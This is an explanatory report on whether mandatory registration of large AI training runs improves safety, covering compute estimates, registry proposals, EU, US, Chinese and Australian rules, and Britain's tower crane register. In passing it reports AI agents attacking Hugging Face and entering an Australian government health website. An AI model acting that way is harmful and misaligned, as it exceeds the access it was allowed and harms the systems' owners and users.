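# Mandatory registration of large AI training runs: does it make anyone safer?

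## What is a register of training runs, and what would count as a safety benefit?

A register of training runs is a list, kept by a public authority, of the large computations that produce AI models. Each entry would record who is running the computation, how large it is, and whatever else the law requires, such as where the chips are or which safety tests the developer has planned. Several governments already require developers of the largest models to notify an authority or to register, and some researchers want the runs themselves registered. Supporters expect a register to make AI safer, but whether it does depends mostly on what happens after the developer submits the information.

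### Training runs and how to measure them

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, plus a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. In a training run, computers feed the model text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to improve the prediction slightly. A large run covers trillions of tokens. Developers then change the parameters in further training runs, called post-training, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

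A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain that regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it without seeing the model's design. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and they concede that the link has weakened as developers get more out of post-training and out of extra computation when the model answers.

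A rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two passes through the model. Making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how performance grows with size, used this estimate. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

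The example is close to a real case. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the simple rule with a detailed count that allows for very long training texts. The detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

Another way to estimate a run's compute is to multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the duration of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Erben and colleagues put the usual share at 20% to 60%. At 40%, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take that cluster about 67 days, which is within their range of two to four months for a modern large run.

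Two things complicate the compute count for any register. First, many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would make the figure about thirty times higher and put it above the EU threshold. Second, reinforcement learning requires a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute for generating practice answers, running a reference model over them, and updating the parameters. For each token of practice, the first two steps each take a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, and the third takes 6. The total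 is therefore about 10 FLOP per parameter if the reference model is the same size.

When training comes in stages like this, it is harder to tell where one run stops and the next begins. Erben and colleagues call the idea of a discrete training run "increasingly ambiguous", which complicates any register that uses the run as its unit.

### Notifying, registering, licensing

People use "registration" loosely for rules that give an authority very different powers. Under a notification duty, a developer must tell the authority about an activity but may go ahead without waiting for a reply. Strictly speaking, registration puts the developer or the activity on an official list, and the entry may or may not be checked. Licensing forbids the activity unless the authority gives permission.

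Under British rules on work with ionising radiation, an employer notifies the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, of low-risk work, applies for a registration for medium-risk work, and applies for a consent, which is effectively a licence, for high-risk work, according to HSE's *How to notify or apply*. A dental practice with an X-ray machine needs a registration. When HSE renewed its records, it told registration holders to expect questions about the extent and purpose of their work, while consent holders would have to supply a safety assessment, according to its *Overview* of the scheme. ONR's *Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017*, a page from Britain's nuclear regulator, calls this matching of requirements to risk the "graded approach" and traces it to a 2013 European directive.

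A register could list developers, models, training runs or computing clusters. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models and uses. Companies are few and easy to find, but an authority can't tell from a company's name what it is training this month. A register of models comes closer to what people worry about, but usually late, since a model is normally ready to register only when training is over. A register of runs could give the earliest warning, if the law can define a run. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters, with their size and owners. Regulators could then see who is able to train a very large model, but not who is doing it.

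### The proposal for a national registry

The best-known plan is for a register of models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed it four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and AI governance who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

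They wanted a registry mainly because governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about these models, and each company could only guess at what its rivals were building. They thought this was illegitimate in a democracy, even if the companies were careful. With a registry, officials would know who was building what. It would also help them enforce existing laws, such as those on export controls or biological weapons, and give the state a core of people who understood the technology.

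In this design, each country sets a threshold slightly above GPT-4. Developers of larger models must confidentially disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but they keep the model and the data files. Registering a model does not require it to meet a safety standard. However, it would be illegal for developers to deploy an unregistered model or for customers to use its services. A developer that files an inadequate or deceptive entry faces substantial penalties, including, at minimum, removal from the registry.

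If nobody may lawfully sell or use an unregistered model, registration works much like a licence. Unlike a licensing office, though, the registration office has no standard by which it could refuse a developer who makes the required disclosures.

The paper also grants that most developers who comply with the registry will mean no harm, but argues that evasion will mark out the others for scrutiny. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the authority can't distinguish a missing entry from a run that never took place unless it has some other way of knowing about the run.

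McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), including Hadfield, published a longer version a year later, *AI Model Registries*. They add fines set as a percentage of a developer's turnover and a duty to confirm or update each entry twice a year. They say a registry may be neither accurate nor useful without consequences for those who ignore it, and they see it mainly as a support for future regulation, since tests and standards for AI safety are still immature.

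*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026, forthcoming in *PNAS*) restates the case for registration in terms of "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's term for what a state must be able to see in order to govern. On this account, the threshold marks the limit of what the state can see, which need not be where danger starts. Hadfield also develops the customers' duty to check the registry. Just as employers must check that a recruit may work in the country and banks must check that a business is properly registered, buyers of AI services would check that a model is registered, perhaps every time they call it. Suspending a registration could then quickly halt a model's deployment. This moves the scheme much closer to licensing, because somebody must judge when a risk is serious enough to suspend. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply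 when a business only uses a model internally.

Hadfield presents it as a strength that people who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree to a registry. That seems right politically, but it also means the argument for legibility could succeed without showing that a registry would make anyone safer.

Her most recent work is about AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop held that August, propose that each agent carry an identifier, like a licence plate, which a third-party registry can trace to a responsible person or company. Checking the identifier would be optional, and the scheme could start without new legislation. Its purpose is to find out who is responsible for a harm. They open with the cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which investigators eventually traced to the company, but they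 are concerned that later attacks may be harder to attribute. A register of training runs would have to help earlier, before a model exists or at least before it does damage.

### From an entry to less harm

For an entry to reduce harm by informing an authority, seven things have to happen:

1. The developer enters the run.
2. The entry is true.
3. Someone at the authority reads it.
4. The reader learns something the authority did not already know.
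5. The authority has the power to act on it.
6. It acts in time.
7. The action lowers the risk.

If any one of these requirements fails, the entry is only a record. Their probabilities also multiply. If, for illustration, each requirement held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, fewer than half of the entries that could have prevented a harm would do so (0.9^7 is about 0.48). If each held eight times in ten, about a fifth would.

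Developers can fail at the first step without intending to deceive anyone. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems. The institute thinks unclear wording about which incidents count may be part of the reason. A registration law that is vague about what counts as a training run could lead to the same kind of omission.

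How closely a registry office can read the entries it receives depends on its staff. In 2025, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to about 2,000. A small office could study 25 entries closely, but with 2,000 it would mostly be filing them.

The earlier a developer has to register a run, the less new information it can give the authority. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice once the developer has decided how much compute the run will get, typically three to four weeks before training begins. With two to four months of training to follow, the authority would have roughly three to five months before the main run ends. But there is no model to test when the notice is filed, and Erben and colleagues accept that it may be of limited use for judging risk. McKernon and colleagues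 would have developers register before public deployment, when there are test results to disclose. The authority would then lose those months of warning, and a company would never have to register a model it uses only in-house.

A registry without standards gives officials little power to act. An official who reads about an alarming test result can ask questions and refer the matter to another agency, but whether anyone can stop the run depends on other laws. Even stopping the run may not lower the risk, if the model was harmless or the developer trains it in another country.

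A register could also improve safety in two ways that skip part of this chain. First, a company that must describe its models to the government has to know what it is building, which Hadfield counts as a benefit in itself. This would help even if no official read the entry, but only where developers don't already keep such records, and given what large training runs cost, they surely keep some. Second, lawmakers could learn from the accumulated entries and write better rules, which is the benefit McKernon and colleagues stress most. This is plausible, but the seventh step would then have to wait for a law that nobody has written yet.

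### Benefit, reassurance and grades of evidence

A verified safety benefit is a reduction in harm, or in a measured precursor of harm, that evidence attributes to the register. The definition includes precursors because the harms that people fear most are rare. If a country opened a register and then went ten years without an AI catastrophe, the underlying rate could still be one every three or four years, since at that rate a ten-year period would pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty. Useful precursors would happen often enough to measure, such as security flaws left open during training, or dangerous capabilities that a developer discovers only after release. If developers would have fixed the flaws anyway, the fixes don't count as a benefit of the register.

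The best evidence for such a benefit would come from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who must register, so that the two groups differ only by luck. A trial of the whole duty is hard to imagine because only a handful of companies train the largest models, but an authority could choose at random which entries to examine closely. The next best evidence is a before-and-after comparison. This is easy to make but also easy to misread, because much else in AI changes over the same months, including the models and the companies' own safety rules. The evidence is much stronger if there is also a comparison group that does not have to register.

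Evidence that records changed decisions ranks next. For example, an inspector might have opened an inquiry because of an entry, or a developer might have delayed a release after the authority's questions. Such evidence shows that somebody acted on the entry, but not whether the action made anyone safer. Opinion ranks last, including expert opinion and argument by analogy.

Advocates of AI registries rest their case on this lowest grade. McKernon and colleagues compare them with American registers of medical devices, nuclear products and dangerous pathogens. But by their account, the authorities also inspect the manufacturers of nuclear products, and for pathogens they confirm the entries by inspection and run background checks on key staff. If those industries are safer as a result, we cannot tell from the comparison how much the register itself contributed. Schemes in other fields, from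 tower cranes to clinical trials, offer better evidence where somebody measured what happened after the register was introduced.

Reassurance is a gain in public or official confidence, whether or not risk has fallen. People usually dismiss it too readily. The 2023 proposal observes that companies register partly so that the people dealing with them can trust that they are not a sham. Much ordinary business depends on that trust. Where a danger is smaller than the public believes, a credible register can calm harmful fear. It may also keep lawmakers from writing a cruder rule in a panic.

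A register misleads people when it makes them more confident than the authority's checks justify. A hospital that finds a model on the register has learned only that the developer submitted a form. If the hospital takes this for approval and skips its own tests, the register has made its patients slightly less safe. A legislature can make the same mistake on a national scale if it assumes that registration has dealt with the problem. A fair test is whether people would be just as confident if they knew exactly what the authority had checked.

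## Which laws already require registration or notification?

As of December 2026, the EU, China and a few US states have laws that require AI developers to file something with a public authority, but the filings have little in common. New York collects a list of companies. China's internet regulator takes filings on public services. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission about a model once they know that its training will pass a compute threshold. The US federal government had a broader reporting duty than any of these but repealed it in January 2025.

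### The European notice

The EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose" model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. As a working test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model and publish a summary of the training data, but needn't notify the Commission. The duty to notify starts at 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of serious harm to health, safety or society across the EU).

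According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the developer learning that it will. Because developers have to set aside chips for a large run well in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before the main run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The notice can reach the Commission before training begins.

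If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep counting compute during training and any later development of the model. Suppose a company plans a main run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and files nothing. After release, it decides to do reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10^24. This will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the company has to notify within two weeks of knowing this.

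The European Commission asks for a short notice that gives the compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describes how the developer estimated it. The developer can estimate the compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture, much like the two methods described earlier. The hardware method would presumably reveal how many chips the company is using and for how long, and the architecture method would reveal the model's size and the amount of training data. The guidelines don't require the developer to say where the chips are, when the run will start or which safety tests it has planned.

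The duty applies to companies anywhere in the world, but only if they put the model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes a company that never sells access to its model but uses it in-house for something essential to a product or service it provides to others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. Developers who release their models as open source must notify too. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a very large model purely for its own research therefore has no clear duty to tell the Commission, even though outsiders know least about such models.

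### Contesting the classification

A developer may argue, along with its notice, that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the burden of proof is on the developer. In its guidelines, the European Commission says the developer should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding anything else that bears on what the model can do, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and expected use of tools. A developer who wants to escape the extra duties therefore has to tell the Commission far more at this stage than one who accepts them.

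The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that there was none. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to have been wrong.

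More developers could seek this exemption over time, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones available, and a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP looks less advanced each year. The trade journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Tens of models would be near the bottom of the range Erben and colleagues projected, but would still mean a steady flow of notices and perhaps of exemption requests.

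The Commission can also designate a systemic-risk model without a notification from its developer. It can do so if a model below the threshold seems to have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified it and didn't. In both cases it first has to find out that the model exists, and the 2023 proposal for a national registry has the same weakness.

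### Does the public list exist?

Article 52 requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's main pages about these duties do not include such a list. Its page on Article 52, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, does not link to one. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page separate from the legal guidelines, tells developers to submit their notices through EU SEND, a confidential filing platform, but gives neither a list nor a count of notices. The list announced in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) is of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content. Secondary accounts mention a list of systemic-risk models dating from May 2026, but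 none of these pages supports them.

The number of notices is also unknown. The closest official statement is on the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has "received information" from developers since 2025 and discussed compliance with them. The page also says that most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice and are carrying it out. Signatories send the Commission their safety frameworks and a report on each model, which is more than a notice alone would provide.

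In March, however, an AI Office official told Bertuzzi (2026) that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including the training data summary the Act requires them to publish. The complaint was about compliance in general, so it is only weak evidence about notices. But the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone at the time, and a company that was slow to publish a compulsory summary may have been slow with other paperwork.

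Even a perfectly kept list could omit some well-known models, because developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is far above the threshold, but it was released in 2024, so the later deadline applies.

Article 52 does not require anyone to verify the compute figure. The Commission must assess the developer's arguments only if the developer contests the classification. The Commission can demand further information, but its first formal requests, in August 2026, were about safety, security and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

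The AI Act also requires registration of some products. Companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to register themselves and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Most of the database will be open to the public. The EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

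### The American duty that lapsed

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require reports from two groups.

The first group was companies developing, or intending to develop, very capable models. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The second threshold was lower because of concern that a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen. These companies had to report, on an ongoing basis, their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft and tampering, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the model performed in safety tests.

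The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, defined as one in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The two thresholds could have required a developer to report a model without requiring the owner of the chips to report the cluster. A cluster would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak speed, it would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Meta's Llama 3 cluster, about a sixth of that size, was far below the cluster threshold but could do the same run in about six months.

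In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Every quarter, US companies would have had to notify the department if they had carried out an AI training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then have sent questions, given the company 30 days to answer, and kept the answers confidential. Unlike any law now in force, the rule would have made the training run itself reportable from the planning stage, whether or not the company meant to sell the resulting model.

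The department never made the rule final, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a review of models, but developers take part voluntarily, so it creates no duty to notify. The review would also be hard to use to count large runs, since developers with something to hide can stay out.

### New York, Illinois and California

States have since adopted their own rules, mostly for "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a compute threshold.

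New York comes closest to registration in the strict sense. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened a portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by that date, as The Paypers reports. A new state office, DIGIT, will oversee them. The law also requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The register lists companies rather than training runs, so registering OpenAI only identifies it as a large AI developer, which the state already knew.

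The registration may still be useful administratively. It establishes which companies must file the other reports and lets the state act against a company that doesn't register, although a spokesperson declined to explain how that would work. New York is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. If the centre finds a problem, it will be mostly because of the review rather than the registration.

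Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which requires more paperwork and more checking and takes effect on the same day as New York's. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management and homeland security authorities, pay a fee, and renew the statement every year. It must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks every three months, or on another agreed schedule, and report critical safety events within 72 hours. Before releasing a model, it must publish a report on the model's intended use, capabilities and risks.

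Illinois also requires each company to have an independent audit every year and send the results to the state. Auditors will check whether the company complies with the law, which involves much more than filing its statement. They may not notice a training run that the company hasn't mentioned, depending on what they ask to see, because checking compliance with a safety framework is different from listing every run. The public will also learn something about incidents, but slowly, since the attorney general has until January 2029 to give the legislature an anonymised report on them.

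California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to notify the state about certain risks and incidents but does not create a register. Developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send that office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A register of released models would miss this internal use.

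California's SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, the law doesn't require the developer to tell anyone that training has begun.

The revenue test creates a gap in all three states. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a model above the threshold without having to register in New York or file Illinois's annual statement. It would still have some of California's lighter duties, such as reporting incidents. Revenue is easy to check and keeps small firms out, but it doesn't show whether a company has enough money to rent a huge cluster.

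### China's filings and Australia's plan

China has collected filings on algorithms for longer than any other country, but its rules apply to services rather than training runs. Under provisions in force since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the company's name, the kind of service and algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for the public. If the documents are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to accept the filing and publish it with a number, which the company then displays on its website or app.

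Interim measures of August 2023 extended this to generative AI services with the same potential influence and added a security assessment. In practice the filing has worked as a licence, because companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they open a chatbot to the public. For the assessment, under the February 2024 technical standard TC260-003, the company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the risks the standard lists concern political content, discrimination or privacy.

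These filings get more scrutiny than the European notice, but they are no use as a record of training runs. The 2023 measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a run of any size can finish before the regulator hears of it. The measures also have no compute threshold, so a small company with a popular chatbot has to file.

Australia may be next. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for companies that offer the most advanced AI in the country, under a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account, lists six proposed duties:

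- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules

Registration is not among them, and the government has not yet published a bill, a start date or a threshold.

The emphasis on incidents is clearly a response to OpenAI's agents getting into an Australian government health website. On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into how this happened and called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. A duty to report such incidents would have addressed that complaint directly. Officials might have learned from a register of training runs that OpenAI was training a powerful model, but not that its agents had entered the website.

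### Companies, models and runs

Most of these laws list companies, models or products. New York and Illinois list companies, China lists services, and the EU's database for high-risk systems lists products. Of the requirements in force, the EU notice comes closest to recording a training run, because it includes a particular model's compute and can be filed before the main run starts.

But the notice still covers a model rather than each training run. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main run starts as part of that model's life, so later training doesn't create a new model. A developer that notifies the Commission of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning doesn't have to file a second notice under Article 52. The Commission may get newer information through the code of practice, but only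 from companies that have signed it. Smaller experimental runs before the main one don't need separate notices either.

Some retraining of other companies' models is also exempt from notification. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's Llama 3 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to retrain it without having to notify anyone, even though that exceeds the threshold for a new model.

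Of these regimes, the American proposal of 2024, which never took effect, came closest to a register of training runs. It would have required reports on both training runs and the clusters able to perform them, but only from US companies and only for runs above 10^26 operations.

| Regime and what it lists | Who files, and what triggers it | When | Content | Who can see it | Must anyone check it? |
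|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 52 notice (model) | Developer putting a general-purpose model on the EU market; more than 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will | Compute and how the developer estimated it; optional case for exemption | Commission; the Act also requires a public list, which the Commission's main pages do not show | Only the case for exemption |
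| EU, high-risk database (product) | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Before sale; rules start December 2027 | Details of the provider and system | Mostly public | Separate conformity assessment, often by the provider itself |
| US, Executive Order 14110 (model and cluster); repealed January 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data; holders of clusters above 10^20 operations per second | On an ongoing basis | Training plans, security, ownership of parameters, test results; cluster location and power | Federal government | No |
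| US, Commerce proposal of 2024 (run and cluster); never final | US companies with runs above 10^26 operations or large clusters | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Notice of the run or cluster, then answers to questions | Commerce Department, in confidence | No, but officials would ask questions |
| New York, RAISE Act (company) | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | By 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Company registration; separate safety frameworks and model reports | State office; frameworks and model reports are public | Review of frameworks, with help from a university centre |
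| Illinois, SB 315 (company) | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Yearly from 2027; risk assessments normally every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure statement, risk assessments, audits | State authorities; frameworks and pre-release reports are public | Yes, a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| California, SB 53 (no register) | Mainly large frontier developers; more than 10^26 FLOP | At release; internal-use risk summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Safety framework, model reports, risk summaries | Frameworks and model reports are public; the rest goes to the state | No |
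| China, algorithm and generative AI filings (service) | Providers of public services that can influence opinion; no compute threshold | Algorithms within ten working days of launch; generative services before launch in practice | Description of the service and algorithm, self-assessment, security assessment | Regulator; basic details are public | Yes, before the regulator accepts the filing |
| Australia, plan of November 2026 (no register proposed) | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | No start date | Incident notices, safety frameworks | Government; frameworks would be public | Independent evaluation of models proposed |

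## What did Britain's tower crane register achieve?

From 6 April 2010 to 6 April 2013, British construction firms had to tell HSE about the conventional tower cranes on their sites. HSE assessed the register before it opened and again after about two years, then advised ministers to close it. The scheme had much in common with a register of training runs. Relatively few firms had to file, the machines were large and costly, and accidents were rare but could kill bystanders. Firms only had to notify HSE, so a crane could keep working without a reply.

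### Eight deaths and a campaign

In 2006 a tower crane collapsed in Battersea, south London, and killed its driver and Michael Alexa, a 23-year-old member of the public. HSE's *Tower crane incidents worldwide* lists other collapses at Canary Wharf in 2000, Worthing in 2005, Liverpool and Croydon in 2007, and Liverpool again in 2009. HSE's investigators found that the collapses had different causes, so no single measure was likely to prevent them all. Tower crane incidents killed eight people in the ten years to early 2010, according to the Department for Work and Pensions news release *Tower crane registration scheme becomes law* (2010).

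Michael's mother, Liliana Alexa, was among those who campaigned for a register, according to Building's *Industry views sought on axing of tower crane safety register*. In April 2008 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee also called for one, and HSE agreed.

When the work and pensions secretary, James Purnell, announced the register in April 2009, his department presented it as a way to improve both crane safety and public confidence (DWP 2009). Judith Hackitt, HSE's chair, said shortly before the launch that the register would help regulators, industry and government "deliver improved safety performance".

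HSE was much less hopeful in its impact assessment, the official estimate of the register's costs and benefits. It expected the main benefit to be "an increase in public assurance". It did not expect "direct health and safety benefits", meaning fewer injuries or less ill health.

HSE's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Notification of Conventional Tower Cranes (Amendment) Regulations 2010* (2010) gives two practical purposes for the register: answering worried members of the public, and knowing more about a crane when investigating an accident. HSE planned to judge its success by whether firms understood and fulfilled their duties and whether both HSE and the public found the information useful, not by whether accidents fell.

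### What firms had to report

Under *The Notification of Conventional Tower Cranes Regulations 2010* (2010), an employer had to notify HSE in writing within 14 days of each "thorough examination" of a crane. These examinations were already compulsory under a separate law of 1998. A competent person had to examine the crane before its first use on a site, and then every six or twelve months or according to a written scheme. The notice had to give:

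- the address of the site
- the name and address of the crane's owner
- details that identified the crane
- the date of the examination
- the employer for whom the examiner had made it
- whether the examiner had found any defect that posed a risk of serious injury

Britain had about 1,800 conventional tower cranes, with around 1,300 in use at any time. HSE expected about 2,500 notices a year and charged £20 for each. Firms already had the information from the examination, so filling in the notice was easy.

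The duty covered only cranes that a crew assembled from parts on a construction site, because the fatal accidents involved those cranes. HSE considered it impractical to register self-erecting cranes, which arrive whole and unfold, because they often stay on a site only briefly. The construction union UCATT saw "no justification" for leaving them out, since the two types work in a similar way, Cranes Today reported during the consultation. The Chartered Institute of Building wanted site visits and active monitoring of cranes in use.

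*Doubts over new crane log*, published in Construction Management when the scheme began, reported that contractors also questioned why HSE wanted a record of cranes that were already standing when it wasn't raising standards for erecting, using and dismantling them. The timing supports their point. The examination came after the crew had erected the crane, and HSE might not hear of it for another two weeks, so an inspector who relied on the register would always arrive too late to watch the erection. Firms also did not have to give notice before dismantling a crane.

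A drafting error could also have left many cranes off the register. The government had meant to exempt companies that only sold a crane, but the original wording exempted anyone responsible for a crane they had bought or acquired on hire purchase. HSE warned that this would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The government rushed through an amendment, which took effect on the day the register opened.

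### What HSE found after two years

HSE reassessed the costs and benefits for a consultation in 2012. *HSE consultation on revocation of Head Protection & Tower Crane Notification Regulations*, a summary by the house builders' trade body HBF, reports that HSE found "no evidence that the intended effects are being realised in any significant way". The register had neither raised standards by helping HSE target its work nor reassured the public. Only three members of the public had asked for information from it.

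The register had also cost firms and HSE more than the first assessment predicted. That assessment put the cost to industry at £72,000 in the first year and £203,000 over ten years, but by 2012 HSE thought that closing the register would save the industry £51,000 a year. The £20 fees on the expected 2,500 notices would alone come to £50,000, so the paperwork itself must have cost firms little.

The public made only three enquiries, or roughly one for every 1,700 notices if firms filed as many as HSE expected. The public therefore barely used the information, and such use was half of HSE's second test of success. The number of enquiries is a poor measure of reassurance, though. People had to ask HSE's information service for the details, and somebody who knew that the register existed might have felt safer without ever calling. HSE would have needed a survey to find out.

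Those who did ask could have learned when a competent person had last examined the crane. But any reassurance would have come from the examination, which the law required with or without a register.

### The Löfstedt review and the closure

By then the register already had an influential critic in Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor who studies risk. In March 2011 the government had asked him to look for ways to reduce the burden of health and safety law without undoing the progress it had brought. In *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, Löfstedt (2011) considered about 200 sets of regulations and found most of them broadly right. But he recommended revoking the crane rules because HSE's first assessment had identified no measurable safety benefit. He also wasn't convinced that a legal duty was the best way to reassure people, since HSE had not considered any alternatives.

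Löfstedt wrote only 19 months after the register opened, and he relied on HSE's forecast rather than on results. In effect, he recommended closing the register because it lacked a benefit HSE had never expected. This is a fair objection to passing the law, but we can learn little from it about how the register was working.

Tony O'Brien of the Construction Safety Campaign said the government was letting the register be "suffocated at birth", before it had time to prove itself, and claimed it had "put firms on their toes", according to Building's *Government proposes to scrap measure as part of regulations cull*. A register could plausibly work this way even if no official reads it, because a firm that must give the regulator an examination date may be less inclined to skip the examination. UCATT's acting general secretary, George Guy, wanted to extend the register to all cranes and all industries,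 and pointed out that a tower crane accident had killed someone only weeks earlier, Construction Enquirer reported.

HSE conceded in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Health and Safety (Miscellaneous Repeals, Revocations and Amendments)* (2013) that the consultation on closing the register produced "no overall clear majority" either way. Of the 57 people and organisations that answered the question about cranes, 43 agreed with closure, but others sent comments against it without answering the question. Building's *HSE recommends ministers abolish crane register* gives a total of 86 responses on the register. If the 29 that did not answer the question all opposed closure, the count was 43 for closure and 43 against.

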